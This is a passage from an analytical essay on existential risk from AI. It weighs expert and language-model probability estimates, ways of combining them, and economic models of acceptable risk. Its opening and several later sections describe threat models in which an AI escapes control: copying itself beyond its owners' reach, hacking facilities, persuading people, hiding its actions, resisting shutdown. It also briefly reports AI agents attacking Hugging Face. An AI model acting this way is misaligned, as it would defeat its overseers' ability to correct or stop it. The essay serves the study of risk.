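They doubt that the checkpoints would work once a superintelligence exists. Such a system could make money on financial markets, persuade people to help it, and hack into facilities it was not allowed to use. It would expect an attempt to switch it off and could prepare by copying itself elsewhere, or by becoming so important to power grids and banks that shutting it down would do great damage.

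This reply relies heavily on the definition of superintelligence. If a system is far better than people at everything that matters, it will get past any obstacle that depends on outwitting it. But no system, however intelligent, can build an extra power station overnight, and Grace's point about limited room for improvement may apply to persuasion and hacking too. The checkpoints could therefore still stop a system that is more capable than people but still depends on them.

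Swoboda and colleagues see more promise in the decision whether to build a superintelligence, but even there people must recognise the danger beforehand and agree not to build it. They may miss the danger because new abilities can appear unexpectedly and developers don't understand their systems well. Competition also gives companies a reason to play it down. When an open letter in 2023 asked for a six-month pause, no leading laboratory joined.

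The checkpoints argument shows at most that people could prevent a catastrophe, not that they will. They might fail to do so for three main reasons.

A checkpoint is useful only if someone notices it in time. OpenAI noticed nothing suspicious until several days after its agents had attacked Hugging Face. A more dangerous system might need only a few days to copy itself somewhere its owners couldn't reach. The people in charge may also be wrong about what is possible. Nielsen (2025) recalls in *ASI existential risk* that Admiral William Leahy, an adviser to President Truman, assured him, speaking as an expert in explosives, that the atomic bomb would never go off.

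**Copies.** A company that can build one artificial mind can run many copies of it. Nielsen imagines a million, each thinking a thousand times faster than a person. How much they could achieve together is uncertain. In a discussion of *rebooting the singularity*, one participant argues that copies of a good engineer, Ava, would each be as good as she is, whereas a company that keeps hiring has to settle for weaker candidates. Another replies that a few more Avas would increase output almost in proportion, but that each further copy would eventually add less. Copies also need chips and electricity, so a very large number of them would be hard to hide from the suppliers.

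**Willing delegation.** People may hand over authority because it is convenient or because their rivals have done so. Nielsen mentions guided missiles and trading algorithms. The algorithms contributed to a 2010 crash that briefly erased more than a trillion dollars in market value. The Soviet Union built a system called Dead Hand to launch nuclear weapons if its leaders were killed. Nielsen thinks it is unrealistic to expect people to turn off a system that has become part of daily life, since even harmful social media platforms have powerful supporters.

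Willing delegation seems to me the strongest of these replies because it doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion or on a system that can outwit everybody. Richards and colleagues are right that a fully automated economy would take many separate steps, but each step could make somebody money.

### How hard would extinction be?

Killing everyone might be difficult even for a system that had taken control. *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, published in 2025 by the American research organisation RAND, examines whether an AI could cause human extinction if it tried, not whether it would want to. It excludes disasters that leave survivors who could rebuild. RAND's three researchers started with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed.

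They studied three types of scenario, which one of them, Michael Vermeer, summarises in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*:

- **Nuclear war** would be cataclysmic, but it probably wouldn't kill everyone, even if an AI launched every warhead in the world.
- **Engineered pandemics** are a plausible extinction threat. The main obstacle is that some communities would isolate themselves, and a few thousand survivors could be enough for humanity to recover.
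- **Climate change** of the ordinary kind would leave people somewhere to live. Deliberate, large-scale production of much more powerful greenhouse gases might not.

According to RAND, none of these scenarios could lead to extinction by accident. To cause extinction, an AI would need four things: the objective of doing so, control over the physical systems involved, the ability to win human help and conceal its actions for long enough, and the ability to keep operating after society collapsed. Vermeer concludes that extinction would be very hard for an AI to cause, but not impossible, and that someone might create a system with all four, perhaps without meaning to.

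The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that warns about such dangers, replied that an AI wouldn't have to kill everyone to take control. The Netherlands surrendered in 1940 after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, only about one in 8,000 of the country's inhabitants. An AI that gained control in a similar way wouldn't have to rush anything that followed. The Observatory also objected that a superintelligence might find methods other than the three RAND studied.

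This is a good objection to treating RAND's conclusion as evidence that people will stay in control, since most of the obstacles RAND found concern finding and killing the last survivors. It is weaker as an argument that AI could cause extinction. Germany had an army ready to occupy the Netherlands, and an AI would also need some lasting means of coercion. Once it had control, it would still need a reason to kill people or let them die, which is the first item on RAND's list. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, likewise insist that evidence for one step towards extinction doesn't automatically support the others.

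### Losing control without a takeover

Humans could also lose control without any AI trying to take it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, David Krueger and others, argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because they depend on them. Employers need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and films and political movements need human creators and followers. Voting and consumer choice matter too, but they are easier to defend when those in power can't manage without the public.

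AI could remove this dependence a little at a time, leaving people with very little power even though nobody had seized it. In a country where AI systems did almost all the work, the government would get its revenue from the companies that owned them and would no longer need to tax wages. It would use AI for policing and defence, so it wouldn't have to worry about officers refusing an order. Citizens could still vote, but they would get their news from AI systems, and AI advisers would write the laws. A minister who wanted to put people back in charge would find that this made the country poorer and weaker than its neighbours.

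The changes would reinforce one another. Companies that relied less on people could use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion, and the resulting laws could make it easier to rely on people even less.

Many objections to the rogue-agent scenario do not apply to this argument. It doesn't require AI systems to have long-term goals, resist being switched off or deceive anyone, and it could apply even if all of them did exactly what their owners asked. RAND's four capabilities are irrelevant because the argument doesn't require a plan to kill people. Slow adoption would give people more time to respond, but adoption is also how they would lose their influence.

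Other objections do apply. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that handing over decisions isn't disempowerment as long as people can take them back or replace the system. Narayanan and Kapoor expect supervising AI to make up a growing share of human work, which would keep people necessary if the supervision were more than a formality. The people who own the machines might also keep their power for a long time, though most of humanity could still lose theirs.

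Grace makes a related objection to the general argument for AI risk. Corporations already have goals that differ from most people's, seek power and can do things no individual can, yet they haven't taken control of the future from humanity. Kulveit and his co-authors have a natural answer, which is that corporations are made up of people and sell to people. They worry about what would happen if that stopped being true.

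### Power in anyone's hands

Nielsen thinks people argue too much about whether superintelligence would escape control. He sees the danger as the power it would give to whoever had it, whether a machine, a government or a small group of fanatics. He relies on Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, that there may be some cheap and easily made technology that could destroy civilisation. Nobody knows of one today, but a superintelligence that greatly accelerated science might find one, because the same knowledge often has good and bad uses. Quantum mechanics, for example, contributed to modern medicine and electronics as well as nuclear weapons.

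Some people would use such a technology. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had more than 10,000 members in the 1990s, and its leaders tried to bring about the end of the world. They killed dozens of people and might have killed many more if they had been more competent. Nielsen fears that AI would give such groups the competence they lack. He also expects people seeking power to be a larger problem than people seeking destruction, since armies and governments would compete for dangerous capabilities even if none of them wanted a catastrophe.

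Alignment would not solve this problem. One company might train its model to refuse dangerous requests, but others could build models that don't refuse, and people can cheaply remove the safeguards from a model that anyone can download. Nielsen thinks alignment research may even increase the danger by making AI more attractive to customers and so speeding up its development. He very much hopes he is wrong. Proof that AI systems will always be obedient tools, or that people can always switch them off, would not weaken his argument, because the people in charge of the switch may be the ones causing the harm.

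Nielsen's argument is more vulnerable to doubts about how much power intelligence brings. A weapon design is useless without materials and equipment, which authorities can control, and defenders would have superintelligent help too. Scientists can also sometimes recognise a danger and stop in time. Some biologists, for example, have publicly given up work on mirror bacteria, artificial organisms that might evade the immune defences of humans and other species. Nielsen accepts that societies have usually dealt with the risks of new technology as they arose, but he doubts that they can keep doing so if AI makes discoveries much faster than institutions can adapt. His argument therefore depends, like the one about a rogue agent, on how fast AI improves, though a dangerous discovery might come well before any AI could run the world by itself.

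## How much weight do expert estimates deserve?

Several steps in the argument depend on judgements that nobody can test yet, such as whether people would regain control after a serious failure. It is hard to leave those judgements to experts and adopt their overall estimate, because experts disagree far more than one would guess from how often 10% came up in 2026. Hinton, the median AI researcher and the median language model all gave that figure, but they were not all answering the same question.

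### What AI researchers answered

The research group AI Impacts has run the largest surveys. In October 2023, 2,778 researchers who had published in leading venues answered its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*. Of these, 1,321 answered one version of a question about the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Their median answer was 5% and their mean was 16.2%.

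The mean was higher because a minority gave very high answers. If nine people say 5% and one says 95%, the median is 5% and the mean is 14%. The psychologist Kauk (2026) reports in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* that the middle 90% of the 2023 answers ran from 0% to 70%. Neither average therefore describes an opinion that researchers share.

AI Impacts ran its next survey in December 2024 but did not publish the results until September 2026. On the same wording, the median answer was 10% and the mean was 18.3%, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio. AI Impacts also tried two other wordings. Across all three, 51% of the 1,489 respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

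The median doubled from 5% to 10%, but the mean rose by only about two percentage points. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a median can jump this far when a small share of them change their minds. If 2% of respondents had said 5% instead of 10%, fewer than half would have given 10% or more.

The low response rate adds more uncertainty than the change between the two surveys. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses, and about 10% of the recipients replied. Suppose those who replied gave a mean of 18.3%. The mean for the whole group would be about 6% if everyone else would have averaged 5%, and about 24% if everyone else would have averaged 25%. Worried people may be more likely to reply, but so may people who are tired of hearing about the worry. Katja Grace, who has led all four rounds of the survey, argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings have led people to underrate the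 survey's methods.

The sample also probably includes too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less in the venues AI Impacts draws on. Everyone answered more than a year before the attack on Hugging Face, so the results can't show whether it changed anyone's mind.

### Different questions, same number

Small changes in a question's wording can have large effects on experts' answers. In the 2023 survey, IFLScience reports, between 41.2% and 51.4% of respondents put the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment above 10%, depending on how AI Impacts worded the question. When the survey asked how good or bad advanced AI would be for humans, with extinction as an example of an "extremely bad" outcome, 38% gave such an outcome at least a 10% chance.

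Researchers' estimates of timing also depend on how the question is asked. In the 2024 survey, they gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When AI Impacts asked when machines would be able to take over every occupation, the 50% date was 2098. Machines that could do every task could presumably do every job, so at least one of these answers can't reflect a settled view. AI Impacts said it didn't fully understand the gap.

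People's probability estimates also don't show which risks worry them most. Portfolio mentions a separate study in which more than 4,000 AI researchers named their main concern in their own words, and only 3% named existential risk. This is compatible with the AI Impacts results, because someone can think a catastrophe has a 10% chance and still worry mostly about disinformation.

Some widely reported figures are about much smaller disasters. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts, who rated 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025. They gave 18 of the risks a more than 10% chance of catastrophic results by 2030 if nothing changed. But the survey counted a million deaths or $100 billion in losses as catastrophic, and $100 billion is a tenth of the damage in Carlsmith's fourth premise. Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI already reached nearly $21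 billion in 2025. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* condensed the results into a single 10% chance of catastrophe and set it beside Hinton's 10% chance that everyone dies.

Another 10% estimate comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. In May and June 2026, the institute asked a panel of experts how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe by 2100 in which more than a tenth of humanity dies within a five-year period. The median expert gave a 2% chance if AI progresses slowly until 2030, and a 10% chance if AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical work by 2030. Most people would survive a disaster that only just met this definition, so the chance of extinction must be lower, though the panel's answers don't show by how much.

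### Superforecasters and specialists

The institute also compared specialists with superforecasters in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held in the summer of 2022. Specialists put the chance of human extinction from AI this century near 3%, a figure quoted in IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. According to Kauk, the superforecasters' estimates were lower by roughly a factor of ten.

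Superforecasters and experts agree on some risks. In the 2026 panel, the median superforecaster gave a 70% chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage in a single event by 2050, and the median expert gave 62%. Superforecasters also expected serious accidents in their reviews of Carlsmith's premises. Someone who wants rules to prevent ordinary AI disasters can therefore cite both groups.

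In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people for what it called an adversarial collaboration, to find out why forecasters differed on the extreme cases. Eleven specialists who were concerned about AI put the chance that it would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%. The other eleven participants, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%, about 170 times lower.

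Both sides read a lot of new material and argued with each other, but neither changed its view much. The journalist Dylan Matthews concluded that the dispute can't be due to a lack of information or of exposure to other views. That seems right for these participants, but the institute had chosen them because they disagreed strongly, and people with less settled views might have changed their minds more.

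Part of the remaining disagreement was about timing. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) reports that even some of the sceptics saw a real chance of a catastrophe within the next 1,000 years. They could accept much of the argument and still think 2100 was far too soon to expect one.

### What divides them

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field (2025) looked for the beliefs that go with being worried or unworried about AI. He emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors at a major machine learning conference, and 111 answered. Their views formed two clusters. People in the first saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to believe that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch them off, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. People in the second saw AI as an uncontrollable agent and expected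 advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation.

This is the same dispute as the one over Ngo's second premise, but the clusters are less uniform than their names suggest. Only 35% agreed that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, and 77% thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Many people who lean towards the "tool" view must therefore think some concern is warranted.

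Field also found that the least worried people knew the least about AI safety. He writes in his summary that only 21% of respondents had heard of instrumental convergence, but his detailed results imply that 37% knew at least a little about it. By either figure, most knew almost nothing about one of the central ideas in AI safety.

Learning about the idea might not make them worry. People who think the danger is imaginary have little reason to read about it, so their scepticism may explain their unfamiliarity. The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration heard the arguments at length and remained sceptical. Worried people can be accused of ignorance too, because the most worried people in Field's survey knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning.

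Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to analyse interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast, whose guests include many prominent people in AI. An earlier version of the study appeared in December 2025. The models split each argument into five kinds of premise:

- definitions;
- claims about current facts;
- forecasts;
- claims about causes;
- judgements of value.

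On existential risk, the guests disagreed about what would happen and what would cause it, but rarely about current facts or whether extinction would be bad. This was less true of AI companionship, where much of the argument was about what counts as a real human connection.

Yann LeCun expects AI to improve gradually and people to develop countermeasures, as they have for earlier technologies. For instance, a person's own AI assistant could block a hostile AI's attempts to persuade her, like a spam filter. By contrast, Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who has put the risk at 99%, compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. He argues that it would require extremely complex software to run for a century or more without a single bug, and that an existential failure would allow no second attempt.

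Yampolskiy's argument is good evidence that safety can't be guaranteed. It is weaker evidence for a 99% risk, because a bug need not be fatal if people can contain its effects. LeCun's argument relies on countermeasures, which usually come after an attack has done some damage, so it holds only if people survive the first serious failure. Both conclusions therefore depend on whether people could recover from a failure, and Carlsmith and the superforecasters also disagreed about this.

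The analysis is limited because podcast guests are not a representative sample of experts, and the models had to supply at least one unstated premise for 76% of the conclusions they examined, though two people checked the results for thirty speakers. But Koçak and colleagues think the adversarial collaboration also suggests that the disagreement comes from different forecasts and different ideas about intelligence and control. Evidence can in principle settle such differences more easily than a conflict of values, though it may arrive too late to be useful.

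### The estimates of 2026

After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, more researchers gave public numerical estimates of the risk. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind called his own figure "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) includes two much higher estimates, from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI.

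| Person | Estimate | Event | Time frame | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10% "not an unreasonable estimate" | AI kills all humans | Ten years | September 2026 |
| Evan Hubinger | More than 10% | AI kills all humans | Ten years | September 2026 |
| Neel Nanda | At least 10% | Human extinction | None reported | Autumn 2026 |
| Geoffrey Irving | About 50% | Human extinction | None reported | Autumn 2026 |
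| Marcus Williams | 70%, reportedly | Human extinction | Three years | September 2026 |

Williams's figure assumes no regulation and no coordinated slowdown, so it is partly a warning about what happens if governments do nothing. The estimates also cover different periods. If the risk were the same every year, Hinton's 10% over ten years would be about 1% a year, while Williams's 70% over three years would be about 33% a year. Williams's annual risk would then be about thirty times Hinton's, although his total is only seven times as high.

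Some people declined to give a number. Paul Christiano spoke on 10 September of a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", as Chivers reported. "Meaningful" could mean anything from 1% to 50%. Among the sceptics, Marcus doubts that extinction is a near-term danger, and LeCun's estimate was already "effectively zero" when Field cited it in 2025. Public estimates therefore cover almost the full range of probabilities.

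### Who gets asked, and who pays them

Several of these estimates come from people who had a reason to speak up. The non-profit Palisade Research interviewed Irving and Nanda for a series with current and former staff of AI companies. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Palisade had recorded 22 interviews and published 12. Palisade admits that the sample isn't representative. It approached people through its own contacts, most who agreed had something they wanted to say, and members of safety teams were over-represented.

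A poll of any group in this debate partly measures who joined the group. People who think superintelligence is a fantasy are less likely to work at a company trying to build it, and people who fear it are more likely to choose a career in AI safety. Superforecasters don't have careers in AI to protect, but they earned their title by answering questions about a much nearer future.

The charge of self-interest also applies to both camps. Safety researchers need people to believe there is a danger worth studying, while a company that wants to avoid regulation has a reason to play it down. Field asked people to rate, from 1 to 5, how much they agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated. Safety researchers averaged 1.57 and people in industry 3.57. Each group's average answer suited its work, though people may have chosen that work because of what they already believed.

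Someone's interest in a conclusion is a reason to check her argument, but it doesn't show that the argument is wrong. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind told Palisade's interviewers that people should be suspicious of her because a laboratory pays her. Coxon said his warning was "not a marketing stunt" and claimed that executives sound sensible in the press but express fear in private. If he is right, their public statements understate their fear, but outsiders can't check what they say in private.

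### What language models answer

In November 2026, Kauk put AI Impacts' question to 241 language models from 33 developers, five times at each available setting. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of models answered between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than the human researchers' 0% to 70%. In 88% of answers, the models chose loss of control over AI as the most likely cause.

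These 241 answers are not additional expert opinions, because language models learn from what people have written, including published surveys and articles about them, and developers then shape how the models answer. In 18% of their explanations, the models referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources. Adding a chatbot's p(doom) to a list of human estimates therefore probably counts some of the same people twice.

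More expensive models gave higher estimates, rising from about 7% for the cheapest to about 13% for the most expensive. Kauk suggests that more capable models might know something about their own abilities, but says his data don't show this. Newer models also agreed with one another more closely, which could simply mean that their developers used more of the same training data or similar methods. For now, the results are best treated as a record of what models write when asked this question. They could still matter, because people who consult several chatbots may come away believing in a consensus that doesn't exist.

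### Can such numbers guide policy?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that estimates of existential risk are too unreliable to guide policy. A trustworthy probability usually has at least one of three kinds of support, and these estimates seem to have none.

The first is a reference class, a set of similar cases to count. An insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire because it has records of many similar houses. Nobody has records of other species that built machines more intelligent than themselves. Comparing AI with earlier technologies gives a low estimate of the risk, while comparing it with the arrival of humans among other animals gives a high one.

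A well-tested theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Astronomers understand how asteroids move, so they can estimate the chance that a newly discovered one will hit the Earth. We have no comparable theory for predicting what goals a given kind of training will produce in a system far more capable than any that exists.

That leaves the forecasters' track record, which is hard to establish for rare events. Suppose a forecaster gives 0.1% to each of a hundred independent events whose true probability is 1%. There is a 37% chance that none of them happens, and her forecasts will then look excellent even though each was ten times too low. Extinction forecasts are even harder to check, because nobody would be left to score them if extinction happened.

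Researchers can check short-term forecasts. For example, respondents to the survey in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) gave at least a 50% chance that an AI system would build a payment processing site from scratch by 2028. But accurate forecasts of this kind are only weak evidence that the same people are right about extinction. Their longer-term forecasts have also been unstable. Between the 2022 and 2024 surveys, the date by which respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people moved from 2059 to 2042. A 17-year shift in about two years makes it hard to put much trust in either date.

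The usual reply is that governments have to decide even if nobody gives a number. When a government chooses whether to let companies train ever more powerful systems, it is acting on a judgment about whether the risk is tolerable. On 12 June 2026 the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models, although experts had not agreed on a p(doom) and had no prospect of doing so. Officials who avoid explicit estimates still rely on implicit ones, which are harder for others to criticise.

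This reply justifies making estimates, but it doesn't make them accurate. A figure of 10% isn't a measurement, and averaging Yampolskiy's and LeCun's estimates doesn't reveal the actual risk. The surveys show that many people who know the technology think the risk is far from negligible, and that very few groups regard catastrophe as nearly certain. A minister can't use the surveys to determine whether the true figure is closer to 1% or 20%, so a policy that makes sense at only one of those figures needs further justification.

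## How should one decide when the probability is disputed?

A government facing such different estimates can try to combine them into one figure. It can also work out how high the risk would have to be for one choice to become better than another, and then judge whether the real risk is probably above or below that level.

### Combining two estimates

Suppose one group of experts puts the chance of extinction at 0.1%, another puts it at 20%, and nobody has a good reason to trust either group more. The two sides in the adversarial collaboration of 2023 were roughly this far apart. The plain average of the two groups' estimates is about 10%.

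Another method is to take the geometric mean of the odds. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so a probability of 0.1% becomes odds of about 0.001, and 20% becomes 0.25. Multiplying the two odds and taking the square root gives odds of about 0.016, or a probability of about 1.6%.

The plain average is right if one group has the correct picture of the world and nobody can tell which. The risk is then equally likely to be 20% or 0.1%, which averages to about 10%. The dispute over AI partly fits this description, since one side expects controllable tools and the other expects agents that resist control.

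The geometric mean is easier to defend if both groups are estimating the same quantity and each is wrong by some unknown factor. If two people guess that a jar holds 100 beans and 10,000 beans, 1,000 may be a better compromise than 5,050. The method also handles new evidence consistently. Suppose researchers observe something that is four times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. Each group should multiply its odds by four, which raises 0.1% to 0.4% and 20% to 50%. The geometric mean is then 6%, whether we combine the estimates before or after the observation. The plain average is 31% if we combine them before and 25% if we combine them after. The results differ because the observation also makes it more likely that the pessimists were right, but the plain average still weights both groups equally.

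Extreme estimates distort the results of both methods. The plain average of two estimates can't fall below half the higher one, however good the case for the lower one. The geometric mean gives great influence to anyone who is nearly certain. If the sceptics said 0.0001% instead of 0.1%, the average would still be 10%, but the geometric mean would fall to 0.05%.

The plain average is better for decisions that depend on expected deaths, because a 50% chance that the risk is 20% adds 10 percentage points to the overall risk. But weighting the two sides equally needs justification. Someone who thinks the sceptics are nine times as likely to be right should estimate the risk at about 2%.

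Combining people's estimates of the whole risk is also safer than combining their estimates of each premise. If one person gives two premises 90% and 10%, and another gives them 10% and 90%, both put the conclusion at 9%. Averaging each premise first gives 50% and 50%, which puts the conclusion at 25%, a figure neither person believes.

### Should opponents move towards each other?

People who disagree about the probability have to decide how far to change their minds. Philosophers call two people epistemic peers if they have the same evidence and are equally good at judging it. In an example from David Christensen, two friends work out each person's share of a restaurant bill in their heads, and one gets $43 while the other gets $45. On the conciliatory view, each should become much less confident and should not favour an answer just because it is her own. On the steadfast view, a friend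 who did the sum correctly may keep her answer, since someone else's mistake doesn't make her reasoning any worse.

The restaurant case is persuasive partly because the friends know from experience that they are right about equally often. Nobody has such a track record on human extinction, so treating superforecasters and AI specialists as peers is partly a guess.

Conciliation also requires people to judge their opponents without relying on the reasoning in dispute. A specialist can't dismiss a superforecaster just because an estimate of 0.1% looks absurd to her, since that judgment assumes her own arguments are sound. But she needn't count every opponent separately, because a hundred people who learned the same arguments from the same few books provide much less evidence than a hundred independent opinions.

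A researcher can reasonably argue for one probability and use a different one when giving advice. If she defends the estimate that her own reading of the evidence supports, others can see where that reading leads. When she advises a minister whose decision will affect people on both sides of the dispute, she has more reason to give her opponents' estimates some weight.

### The price of a year's delay

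We may be able to decide without an exact probability. Suppose the choice is whether to postpone advanced AI by a year, counting only people now alive. About 60 million people die each year, out of some 8.2 billion. If advanced AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths, the delay would lead to 6 million deaths. Extinction would kill everyone, so the delay would save as many lives in expectation as it loses if it lowered the chance of extinction by 6 million divided by 8.2 billion, or about 0.07 percentage points, for example from 5% to 4.93%.

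The answer changes if AI would save more people, or if the delay might achieve nothing.

| Deaths AI would prevent | Chance that the delay reduces the risk at all | Reduction needed if it does (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100% | 0.007 |
| 10% | 100% | 0.07 |
| 10% | 50% | 0.15 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.73 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.73 |
| All | 10% | 7.3 |

Delay could also increase the risk, for example if careful companies stopped and careless ones carried on. Suppose delay has a 30% chance of lowering the risk by half a percentage point, a 10% chance of raising it by the same amount, and otherwise no effect. The expected reduction is 0.1 percentage points, which equals 8.2 million lives saved, so the delay is still worthwhile if AI would prevent a tenth of deaths. If the chance of raising the risk is 20%, the expected reduction saves only 4.1 million lives, which is fewer than the delay would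 lose.

Suppose a year of safety work removes a tenth of whatever risk exists. The delay is then worthwhile if the risk is above 0.73%. The group that says 0.1% should oppose it and the group that says 20% should support it, but the plain average and the geometric mean of their estimates are both above the threshold. If a year's work removes only a hundredth of the risk, the threshold rises to 7.3%, which is below the plain average but above the geometric mean. Finding out how much a year of safety work achieves may therefore be more useful than arguing about whether the risk is 5% or 10%.

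The example leaves out disempowerment without deaths and every benefit of AI except longer lives. It also treats all deaths alike, although many of the people AI would save are old. If each person saved gained ten years, and the average person lost forty to extinction, the break-even reduction would fall to about 0.02 points.

### How much risk would an economist accept?

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) imagines a planner who maximises people's expected wellbeing over time and gives later years less weight. The planner can run an AI that raises economic growth to 10% a year but has a 1% chance of causing extinction each year. Jones chose the 1% as an illustration. He calculates from the value Americans typically place on a life that a year of life is worth about six times what a person consumes in a year.

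Running the AI for another year therefore costs 1% × 6, or 6% of consumption, and adds 10%, so the planner goes ahead. As people get richer, a year of life becomes more valuable compared with extra goods, and the planner stops when it is worth ten times a year's consumption.

How long this takes depends on how quickly extra wealth loses its value, which economists describe with a coefficient of risk aversion. With a coefficient of 1, each doubling of income adds the same amount of wellbeing. The planner then runs the AI for 40 years, until people are 55 times richer, and accepts a total risk of about one in three. With a coefficient of 2, the planner stops after four and a half years, at a total risk of 4%. If the yearly risk were 2%, the first year would cost 12% of consumption, and the planner would never start.

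In Jones's second model, all the risk comes at launch. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) does a similar calculation for an AI that takes over the economy and either serves people perfectly or kills them at once. Its planner also maximises discounted wellbeing from consumption. The table gives the highest risk of extinction that each planner would accept.

| Risk aversion | Jones: growth of 10% | Jones: growth of 10% and half the death rate | Growiec and Prettner: growth of 30% |
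|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 57% | 45% |
| 1.5 | – | – | 0.28% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 0.001% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | – |

The acceptable risk falls so sharply because wealth can improve life only up to a limit when the coefficient is above 1. In Jones's model with a coefficient of 2, a year of life today scores 6, and no amount of money can raise it above 7. An immediate jump from 6 to 7 would justify a risk of one in seven. But ordinary growth would provide roughly half of that benefit anyway, so even infinite wealth justifies a risk of only about 7%. The benefit of longer lives has no such ceiling, so the planner accepts much more risk if AI also halves the death rate.

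Growiec and Prettner prefer a coefficient of 1.5, so their main estimate of the acceptable risk is 0.28%. This figure depends heavily on a less visible assumption about the value of life. Their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times the level at which life would have no value, which makes a year of life worth more than 400 times a year's consumption. Jones puts it at six times. Using Jones's value in their main calculation raises the acceptable risk to about 16%, so neither number should be treated as what economics in general recommends.

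Growiec and Prettner also find that, even with a coefficient of 1, the planner would give up as much as 87.5% of consumption every year to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction. In an economy growing by 30% a year, that would put consumption only about seven years behind where it would otherwise be.

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) gives an answer that is easier to apply to today's economy. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's national income per head. In most of the cases he considers, spending at least 1% of national income a year on reducing existential risk from AI is justified, even if future generations count for nothing. For comparison, Jones estimates that the United States gave up about 4% of its national income in response to Covid-19, which posed a mortality risk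 of roughly 0.3%.

### Surgery or Russian roulette?

Nick Bostrom, who did much to make the danger widely known, makes the strongest case for accepting a high risk. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease deciding whether to have a dangerous operation. He notes that about 170,000 people die every day and that a superintelligence might cure most of what kills them.

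He maximises the life expectancy of people now alive. Without superintelligence, he assumes they would live another 40 years on average. With it, he assumes everybody could have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the only choice is between launching now and never launching, a launch with risk x is better when (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, which holds for any risk below 97%.

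Much of this depends on valuing a year of life a thousand years from now as much as next year. If each year counts 3% less than the one before, a rate Bostrom uses in later models, the limit falls from 97% to 44%. If AI adds only 20 years to life, the limit is 33% even without discounting.

Bostrom's more useful models let people wait while safety improves. In the simplest of these, the best delay in years is

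t = (1/r) × ln[p × (m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

Here p is the risk if AI is launched today, r is the rate at which safety work reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. If the logarithm is negative, launching at once is best. When safety work removes a tenth of the risk each year, this is the case for any risk below about 19%. At 20% the best delay is eight months, and at 50% it is a little over nine years.

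Bostrom's model overstates the harm of waiting. To get a life expectancy of 40 years from a constant death rate, he sets that rate, m₀, at 2.5% a year, which would mean about 205 million deaths in the first year. The real number is about 62 million, because most people now alive are not yet old. With the real death rate, the risk below which it is best to launch at once falls from 19% to about 6%.

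Bostrom also notes in a footnote that the risk can be read as the expected share of people who die. The first calculation would then justify killing 97% of humanity for certain so that the rest could live for 1,400 years. Few people would accept that, so life expectancy can't be all that matters.

In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström reads *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as an argument for speeding up AI and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. In the online discussion of the paper, a critic found it technically correct but with "close to zero relevance for policy". A reply, apparently from Bostrom, says that he would not endorse the paper's way of judging outcomes all things considered, though it may be part of a better one. The paper does not recommend any particular policy.

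People have different interests in when advanced AI is launched. Someone who is old or gravely ill has less to lose from an early launch than a healthy child, and Bostrom thinks that giving priority to the worst off would favour launching sooner. Growiec and Prettner worry that a few political leaders and company heads who are unusually willing to take risks will decide for everybody.

### Precaution and the cost of error

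In 2023 *Nature* published an editorial urging people to stop talking about an AI doomsday. Price and Connelly (2023) replied in *Nature and the Machines* that the more disastrous a failure would be, the less likely it must be before we can safely ignore it. Both men have held senior posts at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk.

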